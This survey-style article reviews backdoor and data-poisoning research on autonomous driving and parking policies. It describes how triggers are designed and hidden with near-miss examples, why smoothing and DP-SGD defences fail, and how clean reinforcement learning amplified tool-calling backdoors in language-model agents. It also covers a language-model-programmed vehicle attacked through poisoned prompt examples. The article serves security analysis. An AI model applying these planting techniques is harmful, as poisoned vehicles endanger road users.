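Suppose a car can enter a bay in two ways. Reversing takes 50 steps and driving in nose first takes 100, and each succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise ends in a scrape. A success gives a reward of 100 and a scrape gives −100, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. The expected discounted reward is 48.4 for reversing and 29.3 for parking nose first, so the policy reverses. An attacker who prefers nose-first parking makes the simulated tyres slip a little in reverse, which lowers the success rate of reversing to 70%. Its expected reward falls to 0.7 × 60.5 − 0.3 × 60.5 = 24.2, where 60.5 is the reward of 100 discounted over 50 steps. The policy now learns to park nose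 first in every bay, and continues to do so on a real car whose tyres grip normally.

Rakhsha and colleagues analyse this kind of attack, and the margin in their definition is 29.3 − 24.2 = 5.1 here. If a tie were enough, the attacker could stop at a success rate of 74%.

A standard result in reinforcement learning is that a policy is optimal if no change of action in a single state would improve it. The attacker therefore doesn't have to compare the target policy with every alternative. In a problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions, this means checking 9,000 changes (1,000 × 9) instead of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. A real car has far too many states to list, so for driving the theory describes what is possible in principle more than it provides a practical method.

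An attacker who can change only the dynamics has less freedom than one who can also change rewards. They can change where an action leads, but the developer's reward still sets the value of each outcome. In the parking example, the attacker can make reversing fail more often but cannot make a scrape count as a success. Daze works within this limit by making every alternative to the target action worse.

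Altered tyre grip is also hard to distinguish from an accidental modelling error, because every simulator gets some physics wrong. A developer who compares the simulated car's motion with a real car's would find the slip in reverse and could correct it without learning whether it was deliberate. The same comparison might miss Daze, which leaves the motion correct on nearly every step.

### When clean training strengthens a backdoor

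The attacks described so far alter the reinforcement learning stage itself. Many driving policies first go through another training stage, such as imitation or general image training, which can introduce a backdoor before reinforcement learning begins. Clean reinforcement learning with an unaltered reward might weaken that backdoor.

Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, found that reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor in language-model agents even when its data, reward and training program are all clean. Poisoned fine-tuning first taught two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, to call an outside tool under the attacker's control. At that point the backdoor was almost undetectable, with a success rate between 0% and 0.2%. Clean reinforcement learning then raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, and to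 between 13% and 30% on separate test inputs.

The models learned the backdoor because obeying it earned more reward, as in the other cases in this section. The attacker had set up the tool to return correct answers, so the models scored higher when they called it than when they solved the problem themselves. Reinforcement learning therefore made this rare habit more common. The tool's answers could also leave biases, such as a preference for a brand, that remained even when the model no longer called the tool.

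Clean training does not always have this effect. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), a backdoor in coding agents stayed about equally strong through reinforcement learning. Planting it had lowered the agents' scores on ordinary tasks, and a short period of clean reinforcement learning recovered most or all of the loss. Training can therefore make a backdoor harder to notice without weakening it, because the drop in performance shrinks or disappears.

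*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports that 5,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, without reinforcement learning, weakened a backdoor in a robot-control model, lowering the attack's success rate from 86.4% to 73.4%. The robot's success rate on normal tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so some of the reduction probably came from worse control overall.

For a driving policy, amplification like Zhang's would require several things:

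- The developer starts reinforcement learning from weights that someone else could have poisoned. This is plausible, since ParkingWorld started from REAP's weights and many road policies begin with imitation.
- The cue for the planted behaviour appears during the clean training. If it never does, the reward can neither strengthen nor weaken the response to it.
- The policy sometimes tries the behaviour. At a rate of 0.2%, it would do so about twice in 1,000 opportunities, which may be enough in a simulator that runs millions of steps.
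- The behaviour earns more reward than the alternatives.

The last condition rules out the most obvious driving backdoors. If a sticker on the wall makes the car accelerate into the car beside it, an untampered simulator penalises the crash, and training in scenes with the sticker should weaken the response. A backdoor that training amplifies must help the car during training and cause harm later. For example, a supplier's weights might include a slight tendency to line the car up with a painted floor marking. If the simulator always draws the marking in the right place, relying on it improves parking, and clean training would strengthen the tendency. The car would then steer wrongly in a real garage where the marking is misplaced. A policy could also learn this shortcut without an attacker, and a test with misplaced markings would reveal it in either case.

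The stages before reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor in other ways. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor in pretrained image networks that becomes active when a developer fine-tunes the network on clean data. The backdoor tended to survive fine-tuning better when the network had also learned the normal task well during poisoning, with a moderate correlation of 0.54. The experiments were on image classification, but a driving policy built on such a network would inherit its features.

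*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed that adding clean examples to poisoned data that has little effect alone can create a backdoor. In one language-model experiment, training only on poisoned examples left the rate of misaligned answers at about 7%, the same as before training. When poisoned examples made up 20% of the training data, the rate rose to 16% with the trigger present and did not change without it. Clarke and colleagues explain that when every example contains the trigger, the model tends to learn to associate the bad behaviour with the task. Adding clean examples of the same task leaves the trigger as the only feature that predicts the bad behaviour.

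The same logic could apply to a policy that learns by imitation. Suppose a supplier's recordings all come from one garage, and all show a certain sticker and the car braking late. A network trained only on these might associate late braking with the garage. If the developer then adds unpoisoned recordings from the same garage without the sticker, the sticker becomes the feature that predicts late braking. Clarke and colleagues used small models and purpose-built datasets, so whether this happens with fleet recordings is an open question. If it does, a developer who tests each supplier's recordings separately could find nothing wrong with any of them.

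## What poisoning experiments on driving systems have shown

One of the most detailed poisoning experiments on a driving agent also starts from altered recordings. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (NeurIPS, 2025), Chen, Feng and colleagues planted a backdoor triggered by the movement of other cars. The poisoned car swerves left or brakes hard when two cars pass it at the same moment, one on each side.

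Nearly all poisoning experiments on driving systems took place in simulators. They differ widely in what the attacker could alter and in what the driving system received as input, and both differences affect how far a result applies to a real car.

### A trigger made of other cars' movements

Chen and colleagues imagine an attacker at an outside firm that annotates driving data. The attacker can change the whole offline dataset but doesn't know the learning algorithm and can't control the training. They point out that driving datasets such as nuScenes and BDD100K relied on outside annotators. The attack requires writing steering commands and rewards and adding whole drives, which an annotator who labels objects doesn't normally do, so a supplier of complete recordings fits the description better.

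To define the trigger, Chen and colleagues use temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen and when. The operator F ("eventually") means that a condition holds at some moment in a time window, and G ("always") means that it holds throughout. For a car and a region R of the road, they define three conditions:

- Reach: F (car in R), so the car enters the region at some point in the window.
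- Avoid: G (car not in R), so the car stays out for the whole window.
- Stay: G (car in R), so the car remains inside for the whole window.

The trigger with two passing cars combines a Reach condition for each, where R₁ and R₂ are small squares on either side of the poisoned car's lane:

Φ = F (left car in R₁) and F (right car in R₂)

Software converts the formula into a score, which is positive if the cars' movements satisfy it and negative if they don't. In the usual method, a car's score for a region is its distance inside the edge, counted as negative if the car is outside. "Eventually" takes the highest score over time, and "and" takes the lower of the two cars' scores. Suppose each region is a square 1 m wide. The left car comes within 0.2 m of the centre of its square, which scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The right car lags behind and never gets closer than 8 m to the centre of its square,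 which scores 0.5 − 8 = −7.5. The formula's score is therefore −7.5, so these movements are not the trigger.

Rule-based cars drove in the simulator, and a program varied their starting positions and speeds until the score was positive. Chen and colleagues recorded these drives, replaced the poisoned car's action with the target action, and set the reward to half the largest final reward.

With poisoned drives alone, the agent also swerved when only one car passed, because that looks much like the trigger in its input. An ordinary test drive would soon have exposed this. Chen and colleagues therefore added an equal number of near-miss drives, in which the other cars did something similar to the trigger but scored −15 or lower, and the poisoned car drove normally. In similar scenes without the trigger, the failure rate fell from 100% to 0% on easy roads, and from 100% to 9% and 11% on the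 harder roads.

Near misses also increase the amount of data the attacker supplies. If the stated poisoning rate of 10% counts only the drives with the trigger, the attacker supplied about a fifth of the dataset.

The agent still responded to a broader range of movements than the formula specified. Movements that score between −15 and 0 belong to neither set of examples, so the training did not determine how the agent should respond to them. When Chen and colleagues raised the limit from −15 to −10, which allowed closer near misses, failures with the true trigger on easy roads fell from 100% to 91%. They also tried to tie the trigger to cars passing at 60 mph, but the agent responded at speeds from 25 to 80 mph, and adding near misses at other speeds did not fix this. A tester may therefore be able to activate such a backdoor without reproducing its trigger exactly.

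### How the poisoned agents drove

The agents drove in MetaDrive, a simulator with road maps of three difficulty levels. Each agent received 259 numbers describing its own motion, the direction of the next points on its route, and lidar-like distances to vehicles within 50 m. It output steering and throttle. Chen and colleagues call this end-to-end driving, but they acknowledge that the simulator supplies the features and the agent never processes raw lidar data. The experiment therefore does not test whether an agent can recognise two passing cars in noisy sensor readings.

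The main comparison covers three learning algorithms. Behavioural cloning (BC) imitates the recorded actions, while BCQ looks for high-value actions that stay close to the recorded ones. Chen and colleagues used the third, Coptidice, for most tests because it had ranked best in MetaDrive in an earlier benchmark. The trigger in this comparison is the simultaneous pass, the target action is the left turn, and the poisoning rate is 10%. A trip fails if the car doesn't reach its destination safely.

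| Algorithm and roads | Reward, clean agent | Reward, poisoned, no trigger | Reward, poisoned, trigger | Failed trips, clean agent | Failed trips, poisoned, no trigger | Failed trips, poisoned, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coptidice, easy | 388.1 | 368.3 | 8.2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Coptidice, medium | 319.1 | 309.7 | 42.6 | 23% | 15% | 100% |
| Coptidice, hard | 267.4 | 264.9 | 50.7 | 18% | 33% | 100% |
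| BCQ, easy | 391.3 | 391.3 | 132.5 | 0% | 0% | 69% |
| BCQ, medium | 256.8 | 241.5 | 38.6 | 22% | 28% | 83% |
| BCQ, hard | 241.7 | 220.2 | 78.5 | 0% | 37% | 78% |
| BC, easy | 210.5 | 95.3 | 49.7 | 21% | 33% | 90% |
| BC, medium | 180.3 | 183.6 | 34.8 | 42% | 45% | 71% |
| BC, hard | 207.6 | 218.6 | 193.2 | 25% | 35% | 31% |

The attack succeeded most clearly against Coptidice on easy roads. Without the trigger, the poisoned agent completed every trip and earned only 5% less reward than the clean agent. With the trigger, its reward fell to 8 and it failed every trip.

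In other rows of the table, the attack is much less stealthy. On hard roads, BCQ's failure rate without any trigger rose from 0% to 37%, and on easy roads BC lost more than half of its reward. A developer with a clean agent for comparison would notice either change.

BC barely learned the backdoor on hard roads. It failed in 31% of trips with the trigger and 35% without. Each figure comes from 100 trips and could be off by about 9 points, so the difference is not meaningful. BC ignores rewards, so only the altered actions could have taught it the response. Chen and colleagues suggest that BC may be less susceptible to this kind of manipulation, but also note that it drives poorly even when trained on clean data. BC did learn the response in easier settings, so imitation learning is not a reliable protection.

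BC-safe learns only from drives with a low safety cost, but it still failed in 71% of triggered trips on hard roads. The poisoned drives are short and have low costs, so they pass this filter. The filter may even have increased the poisoned share of the training data by removing risky clean drives. The fifth algorithm, CDT, failed in 65% to 73% of triggered trips, compared with 15% to 34% without the trigger.

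More complicated triggers were harder to plant. With a trigger in which one car brakes suddenly while another overtakes, Coptidice failed in 90% of trips on easy roads, 73% on medium roads and 56% on hard roads. Simulated rain and fog had little effect on the simultaneous-pass trigger, with failure rates of 100% in rain and 89% in fog. The fog was mild, however, and removed 5% of the distance readings.

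The results for medium and hard roads need some caution because the paper's tables are inconsistent. The clean reward of 319 is listed under medium roads in the main results but under hard roads in the comparison of left turns and braking, and some poisoned results are switched in the same way. The easy-road results do not have this problem. The paper also gives no error bars, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

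Chen and colleagues checked how often the triggers occur by chance, using recordings of American traffic from 2005 and 2006. Two cars passed simultaneously in 0.13% of passing events, or about one in 770. If other vehicles pass a fleet's cars 100,000 times a day, about 130 of those passes would match this trigger. A poisoned fleet would therefore swerve without an attacker nearby, which would cause harm but also reveal that something was wrong.

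### Two defences during training

Chen and colleagues tested two defences that a developer could apply to a suspect dataset. The first smooths the recorded actions by averaging each one with its neighbours. With equal weights over three steps, a sudden brake recorded as 0, 0, −1, 0, 0 becomes 0, −0.33, −0.33, −0.33, 0. The second, DP-SGD, changes the learning algorithm by limiting how far any one example can shift the network and adding random noise to each update. Chen and colleagues set the limit at 4, so an update of size 8 would be halved.

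| Roads and target action | Failed trips, no defence | Failed trips, smoothing | Failed trips, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, left turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Easy, braking | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| Medium, left turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium, braking | 100% | 24% | 100% |
| Hard, left turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hard, braking | 100% | 31% | 100% |

Smoothing worked fairly well against braking. On easy roads it raised the triggered reward from 35 to 319, close to normal driving. It did not prevent failures from the left turn. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the more intricate coordination of steering and speed, but a simpler explanation may be that averaging spreads a command over several steps without changing its total, so the car still turns through roughly the same angle. The car also loses roughly the same speed when it brakes, but it can speed up again afterwards,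 whereas leaving the road ends the trip.

The test doesn't include how much reward the smoothed agents earn without the trigger. A developer would need that figure before using the method, because smoothing also blurs recordings of drivers who brake hard for good reason.

DP-SGD works best when a few examples produce large, unusual updates to the network. It failed here because the poisoned examples made up a tenth of the dataset and produced small updates in the same direction, so the network learned from them as it would from an ordinary traffic pattern.

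### When the policy needs a memory

The 259 numbers in MetaDrive describe the present moment. A policy that receives nothing else can detect two cars ahead, one on each side, but not that they have just passed. This would explain why the speed of the pass hardly mattered. The trigger was probably the resulting arrangement of cars rather than the movement that produced it.

Yu and Liu (2022), in *Don't Watch Me*, used a trigger that depends on the order of events. A single car ahead moves into the poisoned car's lane, cruises briefly, then returns to its own lane and slows down. By the end it is back in an ordinary position, so only a policy that remembers the last few steps can distinguish the trigger from normal traffic. They also set conditions on distance, lane and speed, so the same manoeuvre further away would not count as the trigger.

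Their attacker has far more access than Chen's. The customer hands over the whole training job, and the attacker changes the rewards while the policy learns. In 30% of training episodes, the simulator tries to stage the manoeuvre. For a short time afterwards, the policy receives a reward for crashing and for driving close to the car in front. The false reward for a crash is at least 2.5, whereas a car at 30 m/s with a 72 m gap normally receives about 0.7 per step. The customer could therefore detect the attack by checking the range of rewards, but would need the provider's training logs.

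The experiment used highway-env, a simple traffic simulator. The policy received the positions, speeds and headings of up to seven vehicles, including its own, and chose one of five commands, such as "turn left" or "slow down". A conventional controller then steered the car, so this was not end-to-end control. Yu and Liu counted an attack as successful if the car crashed within a set time after the trigger. They compared three networks, which differ in whether they have a memory and whether they have an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to the vehicles that matter most:

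| Scenario | Success, memory and attention | Success, memory only | Success, attention only | Crashes without trigger, memory and attention (clean → poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, one manoeuvre | 100% | 39% | 4% | 4% → 4% |
| Highway, another manoeuvre | 100% | 33% | 5% | 4% → 2% |
| Overtaking on a two-way road | 100% | 64% | 0% | 4% → 4% |
| Roundabout | 98.5% | 79% | 31% | 20% → 24% |

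The network with both features drove best and was the easiest to poison. Once poisoned, it usually crashed within 2 to 4 seconds of the trigger, while its reward in normal driving stayed within 3.1% of the clean network's. The backdoor hardly worked on the network without a memory. That network crashed in 31% of roundabout trips with the trigger, but the attack may have contributed little, because the network also crashed in 36% of roundabout trips without the trigger.

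Yu and Liu do not report how often a clean policy crashes after the same manoeuvre, a car cutting in and slowing down, which makes their success rates harder to interpret. On the highway, the low rate for the attention-only network suggests that the manoeuvre isn't dangerous in itself. In the roundabout, where the clean network crashes in a fifth of trips, part of the 98.5% success rate could be due to ordinary bad driving.

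Two detectors from image classification also failed to separate the 494 poisoned samples from the rest when Yu and Liu applied them to 24,000 driving samples. Both use a network's internal signals. The spectral signatures method flags samples that stand out along one direction, and activation clustering divides the samples into two groups, one of which is meant to contain the poisoned samples. Each method examines one sample at a time, but a single moment of this manoeuvre looks like ordinary traffic.

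### Poisoning without a false action or label

In the experiments above, someone comparing each recorded action or reward with the scene could find entries that don't fit. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, tested a *clean-label* attack, which leaves every recorded action unchanged. The attacker adds a small red square to the corner of some images in which the expert accelerated. Accelerating was the right action in all of these images, but the policy learns to associate the square with accelerating.

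Kalra and colleagues poisoned a policy that learned by imitation to drive in Car Racing, a simple game with images of 96 by 96 pixels and five possible actions. They added a red square of 3 by 3 pixels to 5% of the acceleration images, or 2.31% of the dataset. The poisoned policy accelerated in 96.5% of images with the square, compared with 30.8% when they added no square. Its average reward in normal driving was 839, compared with 841 for a clean policy. Normal driving got worse only when the square was on more than 70% to 80% of the acceleration images, presumably because the policy had started accelerating only when the square appeared.

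The harm depended on when the square appeared. When it appeared on 100 randomly chosen steps, the average reward fell only from 833 to 795, since accelerating on a straight road does little damage. Kalra and colleagues then showed the square on steps where the policy was almost certain to take a different action, such as turning left in a sharp bend. The reward fell to −4,732, although this varied greatly between trips. A tester who shows a suspected trigger only on straight, empty roads could therefore miss a dangerous backdoor, even one that works nearly every time.

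These well-timed attacks required the attacker to read the policy's action probabilities and insert the square into the policy's view at chosen moments, which a sticker on a wall can't do. The experiment also didn't test a printed square, whose size and brightness would change as the car moved.

An attacker can also poison training data without access to any file. In *Bait and Switch* (2020), Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues assumed that a developer retrains a traffic-light recogniser in a new town. The attacker controls electronic billboards beside the lights. During data collection, each billboard shows a dog, a cat or a fish, depending on the colour of the light. Annotators label every light correctly, but the network learns to predict the colour from the pictures. After training, the attacker swaps the pictures to make the network misread the lights.

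They tested this in CARLA, in a simulated town with 37 traffic lights. Retraining is necessary in this scenario, because the recogniser from the first town was right only 65.5% of the time in the second. Clean retraining raised its accuracy to 98.3%, even with the billboards in view, so the pictures did not confuse an unpoisoned network. The poisoned networks were less accurate once the pictures had changed:

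| Lights with billboards during training | Accuracy, same billboard positions in the test | Accuracy, billboards at other lights too |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 37 | 77% | 85% |
| 5 of 37 | 69% | 75% |
| 9 of 37 | 64% | 73% |
| 18 of 37 | 62% | 63% |
| 37 of 37 | 33.9% | not applicable |

Even with a billboard at every light, the network still relied at least partly on the lights. Each picture now accompanied a different colour, so a network relying entirely on the pictures would have been wrong every time. Retraining only the last layers, which hold about a fifth of the network's parameters, gave some protection. With 18 poisoned lights, accuracy at those lights was 73.7%, compared with 62.4% when the whole network was retrained.

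Patel and colleagues measured recognition, not driving, so their results don't include how often a car would have run a red light. Their attacker must also control several billboards during both training and use. The experiment is still useful because it contradicts the common assumption that secure files and honest labels are enough to keep training data clean.

### A full-size vehicle in a closed area

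The experiment closest to a real road is in *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which attacked vehicles that follow programs written by a language model. A person types an instruction, and GPT-3.5-turbo turns it into calls to the vehicle's driving and camera functions. The model learns the format from a few example programs in its prompt, some of which the attacker has poisoned. Unlike in end-to-end reinforcement learning, no driving policy learns from rewards, and the language model's weights stay the same.

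The attack has two triggers. A word such as "slowly" in the instruction makes the model write a program with a hidden fault. The fault takes effect only when the vehicle's camera detects a specific printed picture of a dog in a helmet. The attacker must also get a harmful function into the vehicle's software, for example through an update, which requires more access than poisoning the examples alone.

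For the main test, the researchers used a pre-release commercial autonomous vehicle in an enclosed area with no other traffic. The vehicle had to drive straight slowly and stop behind a cardboard box. It stopped in time in all ten trials without the picture, but hit the box in eight of ten trials with the A4-sized picture beside the lane. In the other two, the camera missed the picture because of the distance and angle. In three of the eight collisions, the vehicle began to warn and brake in the last half-second, too late to stop.

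With ten trials per condition, the 95% confidence intervals are 49% to 94% with the picture and 0% to 28% without it, so the effect is very unlikely to be chance, though its size is uncertain. The result shows that a camera on a full-size vehicle can pick up a small printed trigger. The experiment didn't test whether a neural network trained to drive would respond to one, because an object detector recognised the picture and ordinary program code handled everything after that.

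This test would probably count as level III, a test on a vehicle outside normal traffic, on the four-level scale of Fernández Llorca and colleagues. Their 2024 table also lists a level II attack that made a route planner choose poor routes. Results from MetaDrive and highway-env would also be level II.

| Experiment | What the attacker altered | Amount altered | Input to the driving system | Where tested |
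|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Recorded scenes, actions and rewards | 10% of the data, plus near misses | Distances and other simulator features | MetaDrive |
| Yu and Liu | Traffic and rewards during training | Up to 30% of episodes | Positions and speeds of vehicles | highway-env |
| Kalra and colleagues | Recorded images | 2.31% of the data | Small game images | Car Racing |
| Patel and colleagues | Billboards in the street | 3 to 37 of 37 lights | Camera images, for recognition only | CARLA |
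| Liu, Zhou and colleagues | Example programs and a software function | 6 of 12 examples | Typed instruction and camera detections | Toy robot and full-size vehicle |

### What carries over to parking

No one appears to have published an experiment that poisoned a trained parking policy, though this is hard to confirm. The nearest case is a smaller test by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in which a toy robot parked in a model bay with a barrier. The attack succeeded in 95% of 20 trials with the picture in view. Without it, the robot failed to park in 25% of trials, so the system was already unreliable. A program written by a language model controlled this robot too.

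Chen and colleagues' results probably carry over best to parking policies that learn from recordings, such as SEG-Parking and the quantised-action method, which also have similar inputs. Poisoning 10% of SEG-Parking's 300 recorded episodes would mean 30 altered episodes and perhaps 30 near misses. The recordings already contain many random actions, so a few sudden turns or stops would not look suspicious.

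Conservative Q-learning, which both parking methods use, might not protect against poisoning, because it favours recorded actions, and in a poisoned scene the recorded action is the one the attacker chose. Chen and colleagues did not test this algorithm, so how poisoning affects it is an open question.

Chen and colleagues claim that poisoning has equivalent effects in online and offline learning, but they tested only offline learning. Policies such as ParkingWorld and REAP learn online, where the simulator's normal crash penalty would weaken the backdoor unless the attacker kept altering the training, as Yu and Liu did with rewards and Daze did with the simulator's response.

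The evidence is also thinner for policies that use cameras. The two experiments with traffic triggers bypassed image recognition, and Kalra and colleagues added their patch digitally. Daze's robots responded to a real object, but they used depth cameras in plain rooms. *Bait and Switch* is relevant to the scanned car parks in which REAP trains, because an object present during the scan becomes part of the training scene. However, the policy would learn from the object only if its presence helped predict which actions are rewarded, and a poster that hangs on the same wall in every episode may not help.

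An attack on automated parking would need different triggers from one on road driving. Two cars can't pass a vehicle on both sides while it reverses into a bay, but a neighbouring car pulling out halfway and stopping could serve as a trigger. SEG-Parking and the quantised-action method each trained with only one moving car, so a policy like theirs would have encountered few such movements, and chance activations in normal use might be rarer than on a road.

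Low speed reduces the damage from a collision more than it reduces the chance of one. Yu and Liu's poisoned car took an average of 1.8 to 4.4 seconds to crash, depending on the scenario. In that time, a car reversing at 0.8 m/s travels 1.4 to 3.5 m, far more than the roughly 10 cm between the car and the side panels in REAP's mechanical slot.

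## Whether end-to-end control is more exposed than a modular system

The poisoning experiments so far each attacked a single driving system, and none compared an end-to-end policy with a modular system doing the same job, so they don't show which design a developer should choose. Judging by other evidence, a backdoor in an end-to-end policy is probably harder to find and remove than one in a separate module, but no one has shown that it is easier to plant.

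### Where the arguments for the claim come from

The most direct argument that end-to-end control is more exposed is that no intermediate result in a strict end-to-end network has to be correct. In a modular parking system, perception has to draw a box around the neighbouring car, and an engineer can compare that box with the car's measured position. An end-to-end network only has to steer well. It may represent the neighbouring car internally, but its training doesn't determine where or in what form, so the engineer has nothing to compare. This problem comes from being end-to-end, whatever the training method. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists the lack of interpretability as a significant challenge for end-to-end systems, and the work of building and maintaining the connections between modules as the drawback of modular ones.

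Any large neural network that takes in images can learn to treat any feature of the scene as a trigger, so a modular system's lane detector can learn to respond to a sticker just as an end-to-end policy can. The sticker has more influence in the end-to-end design, because it can lead to any steering angle. In a modular system, a planner that receives only boxes and free space never gets the sticker's colour or shape, and a poisoned detector can affect the car only by misreporting lanes or objects. This restriction doesn't stop triggers made of traffic, such as the two passing cars that Chen and colleagues used, which would reach a modular planner as two ordinary boxes.

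The designer of an end-to-end network can have it output steering and speed commands directly, or a future path that software can check before the car drives it. According to *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), the best planners in closed-loop tests, where the planner's choices affect what happens next, output a future path and a separate target speed. At 0.8 m/s, a steering command lasting a tenth of a second covers 8 cm, while a two-second path covers 1.6 m, which is enough for the software to detect that the car is heading for a wall.

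Delayed reward in reinforcement learning can also hide which training step taught the behaviour. In a poisoned imitation dataset, the trigger and the target action are usually in the same record, so an investigator who suspects a certain trigger can search for it. In reinforcement learning, an action's value also depends on later steps, and Daze plants its backdoor without altering any rewards. This problem also affects a modular system whose planner learns by reinforcement learning, but not an end-to-end policy trained only by imitation.

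Finally, a single training run may shape the whole chain from perception to steering, which does follow from end-to-end training. When the driving objective adjusts every part of the network, poisoned drives can change how it perceives as well as how it steers, and an engineer can't simply replace the affected part. In a modular system, poisoned lane images change only the lane detector, which the engineer can replace.

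However, training the parts separately doesn't contain the damage while the poisoned part is in use. In BadDreamer, Shuai and colleagues attacked a video model, and its false forecasts misled even a planner trained on clean paths.

### Backdoors in separate modules

Researchers have planted backdoors in several of the modules that an end-to-end policy would replace. For lane detection, the main example is *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022). The trigger is two traffic cones in the next lane, close to the lane boundary, one upright and one on its side. The attacker supplies or annotates data and doesn't know which detection method the developer will use.

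They took 3,626 training images from a public dataset, added the cones to between 20 and 100 of them, and redrew the lane in the wrong direction. They then trained four kinds of lane detector and measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the one implied by the detected lane. Each test used 50 images with the cones and the same 50 without:

| Lane detector | Error without cones, after poisoning | Error with cones, 20 poisoned images | Error with cones, 100 poisoned images |
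|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.8° | 22.3° | 24.6° |
| LaneATT | 0.6° | 24.6° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.5° | 15.8° | 20.8° |
| PolyLaneNet | 2.7° | 23.4° | 24.6° |

Poisoning twenty images, or 0.55% of the dataset, did nearly as much damage as poisoning a hundred. Unpoisoned detectors were off by only about 1 to 3 degrees with the cones in view, so the cones alone did not cause large errors. The angles seem to be measured in the image rather than on the ground, so a car would not necessarily turn by the same amount.

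A second version of the attack keeps the annotations correct. Developers usually shrink images before training, and an attacker can alter a photograph so that it looks normal at full size but turns into a different picture when shrunk. The annotator correctly labels a right-hand bend with no cones, but the network receives a left-hand bend with cones under the same label. This version produced average errors of 21 to 35 degrees. A developer could catch it by inspecting the images after shrinking, but annotation firms normally check the originals.

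Han and colleagues also tested the attack on a Baidu Apollo development vehicle and a small unmanned vehicle, on a road and in a car park. In one test the unmanned vehicle identified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, turned left and hit the trees beside the road. The paper gives examples from these drives but no success rate. Its introduction mentions a success rate of about 96%, apparently on the public dataset, but the main results are reported as angles.

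Later results suggest that the success rate depends heavily on the roads and the detector. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, ran Han's attack with 10% of the data poisoned. They measured success mainly by how many lane points landed within 20 pixels of where the attacker wanted them. The attack's success rate was 60% to 93% on motorway images and 63% to 69% on more varied city images. Their own attack uses an image generator to add mud or a cone to the most sensitive part of the road. Its success rate was 81% to 95% on motorway images and 67% to 76% on city images, but only 57% on 100 photographs of real cones on closed roads. They did not drive a car with the poisoned detector.

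Attackers can also poison the module that predicts where other road users will go. In *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023) used a slightly altered path of the nearest car as the trigger. To make the false predictions look right in the training data, they bent the road on the map to follow the false path. They poisoned 5% of the samples. For a prediction model called HiVT, the average error on normal traffic rose from 0.66 m to 0.75 m, and with the trigger it was 3.67 m. The error grew by more than 1 m in 91% of triggered cases. A typical car in the middle of an urban lane has about 1 m of space on each side, so an error of that size can put a neighbouring car's predicted path in the wrong lane. They measured only predictions, and a cautious planner might still have left enough room.

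Modular systems may also have more suppliers. Suppose that five companies each provide one module, and each has an independent 1% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least one module is poisoned is then 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, compared with 1% for a single supplier. End-to-end control loses some of this advantage when the network starts from someone else's pretrained image model and learns from several companies' recordings. In a modular system, though, a compromised supplier controls only one module, and that module's output may conflict with a second sensor or a stored map.

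The number of published attacks is a poor guide to which design is weaker. *AD$^2$* (2026) notes that most attack studies target modular systems and that researchers have only recently begun to examine end-to-end ones. Lane detectors, for example, have been attacked in many studies partly because they have been around longer and are easy to test on their own.

### Two direct comparisons, without poisoning

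*Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, by Wu, Zhou and colleagues, is the closest thing to a direct comparison, though it disturbs the steering of finished agents rather than poisoning their training. It tested a modular and an end-to-end agent on a simulated motorway in CARLA. A short version, *Effects of Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks on Autonomous Driving Agents*, appeared at a conference in May 2023. Each agent had to overtake six slower cars, and without an attack both did so without a collision. The attacker was a neural network with its own camera. It learned to cause side collisions by adding small errors to the steering during an overtake, and it could not control the throttle or brakes.

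The modular agent was CARLA's built-in autopilot, which plans a path from map information and follows it with PID controllers. A PID controller corrects the steering according to the car's current distance from the path, the accumulated total of that error, and its rate of change. The end-to-end agent was trained with soft actor-critic on images in which the simulator had already coloured each object by type.

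Each agent drove ten times at each of 13 attack strengths. Most attacks succeeded once the average disturbance exceeded about 0.6 for the modular agent and 0.5 for the end-to-end agent, on a scale where 1 is the largest steering adjustment an agent can make in one step. Successful attacks took an average of 1.14 seconds against the modular agent and 0.87 seconds against the end-to-end agent. Wu and colleagues attribute the modular agent's greater resistance to its PID controller, which corrects any drift immediately. They suggest that the end-to-end agent gave up some precision for speed because it was rewarded for both.

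The follow-up paper, *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks* (Wu, Lou and colleagues, 2025), reports a less one-sided result. It adds a third agent, a learned policy that receives eight numbers from conventional modules instead of images. The modular agent again coped best with small disturbances but was highly susceptible to large ones. The end-to-end agent was less precise in normal driving and under weak attacks, but it withstood strong attacks better. The third agent stayed stable up to a certain attack strength and then got much worse. The study tested only one agent of each design, tuned for one stretch of motorway, so a different reward or controller setting might change the ranking.

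These test-time attacks are very weak evidence about poisoning, because all the agents were clean and the modular agent, as described, had no learned part to poison. The PID controller's advantage also disappears if the planned path is wrong. The controller brings the car back to the path when an attacker pushes the steering, but if a poisoned planner draws a path into a parked car, the controller follows that path accurately.

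The defence in the 2025 study probably has the same limit. It adds a learned correction when a detector finds that the car has deviated abnormally from its expected motion, and it reduced path-tracking error under attack by 78%. But a car that obeys a poisoned command moves as commanded, so the detector may find nothing abnormal.

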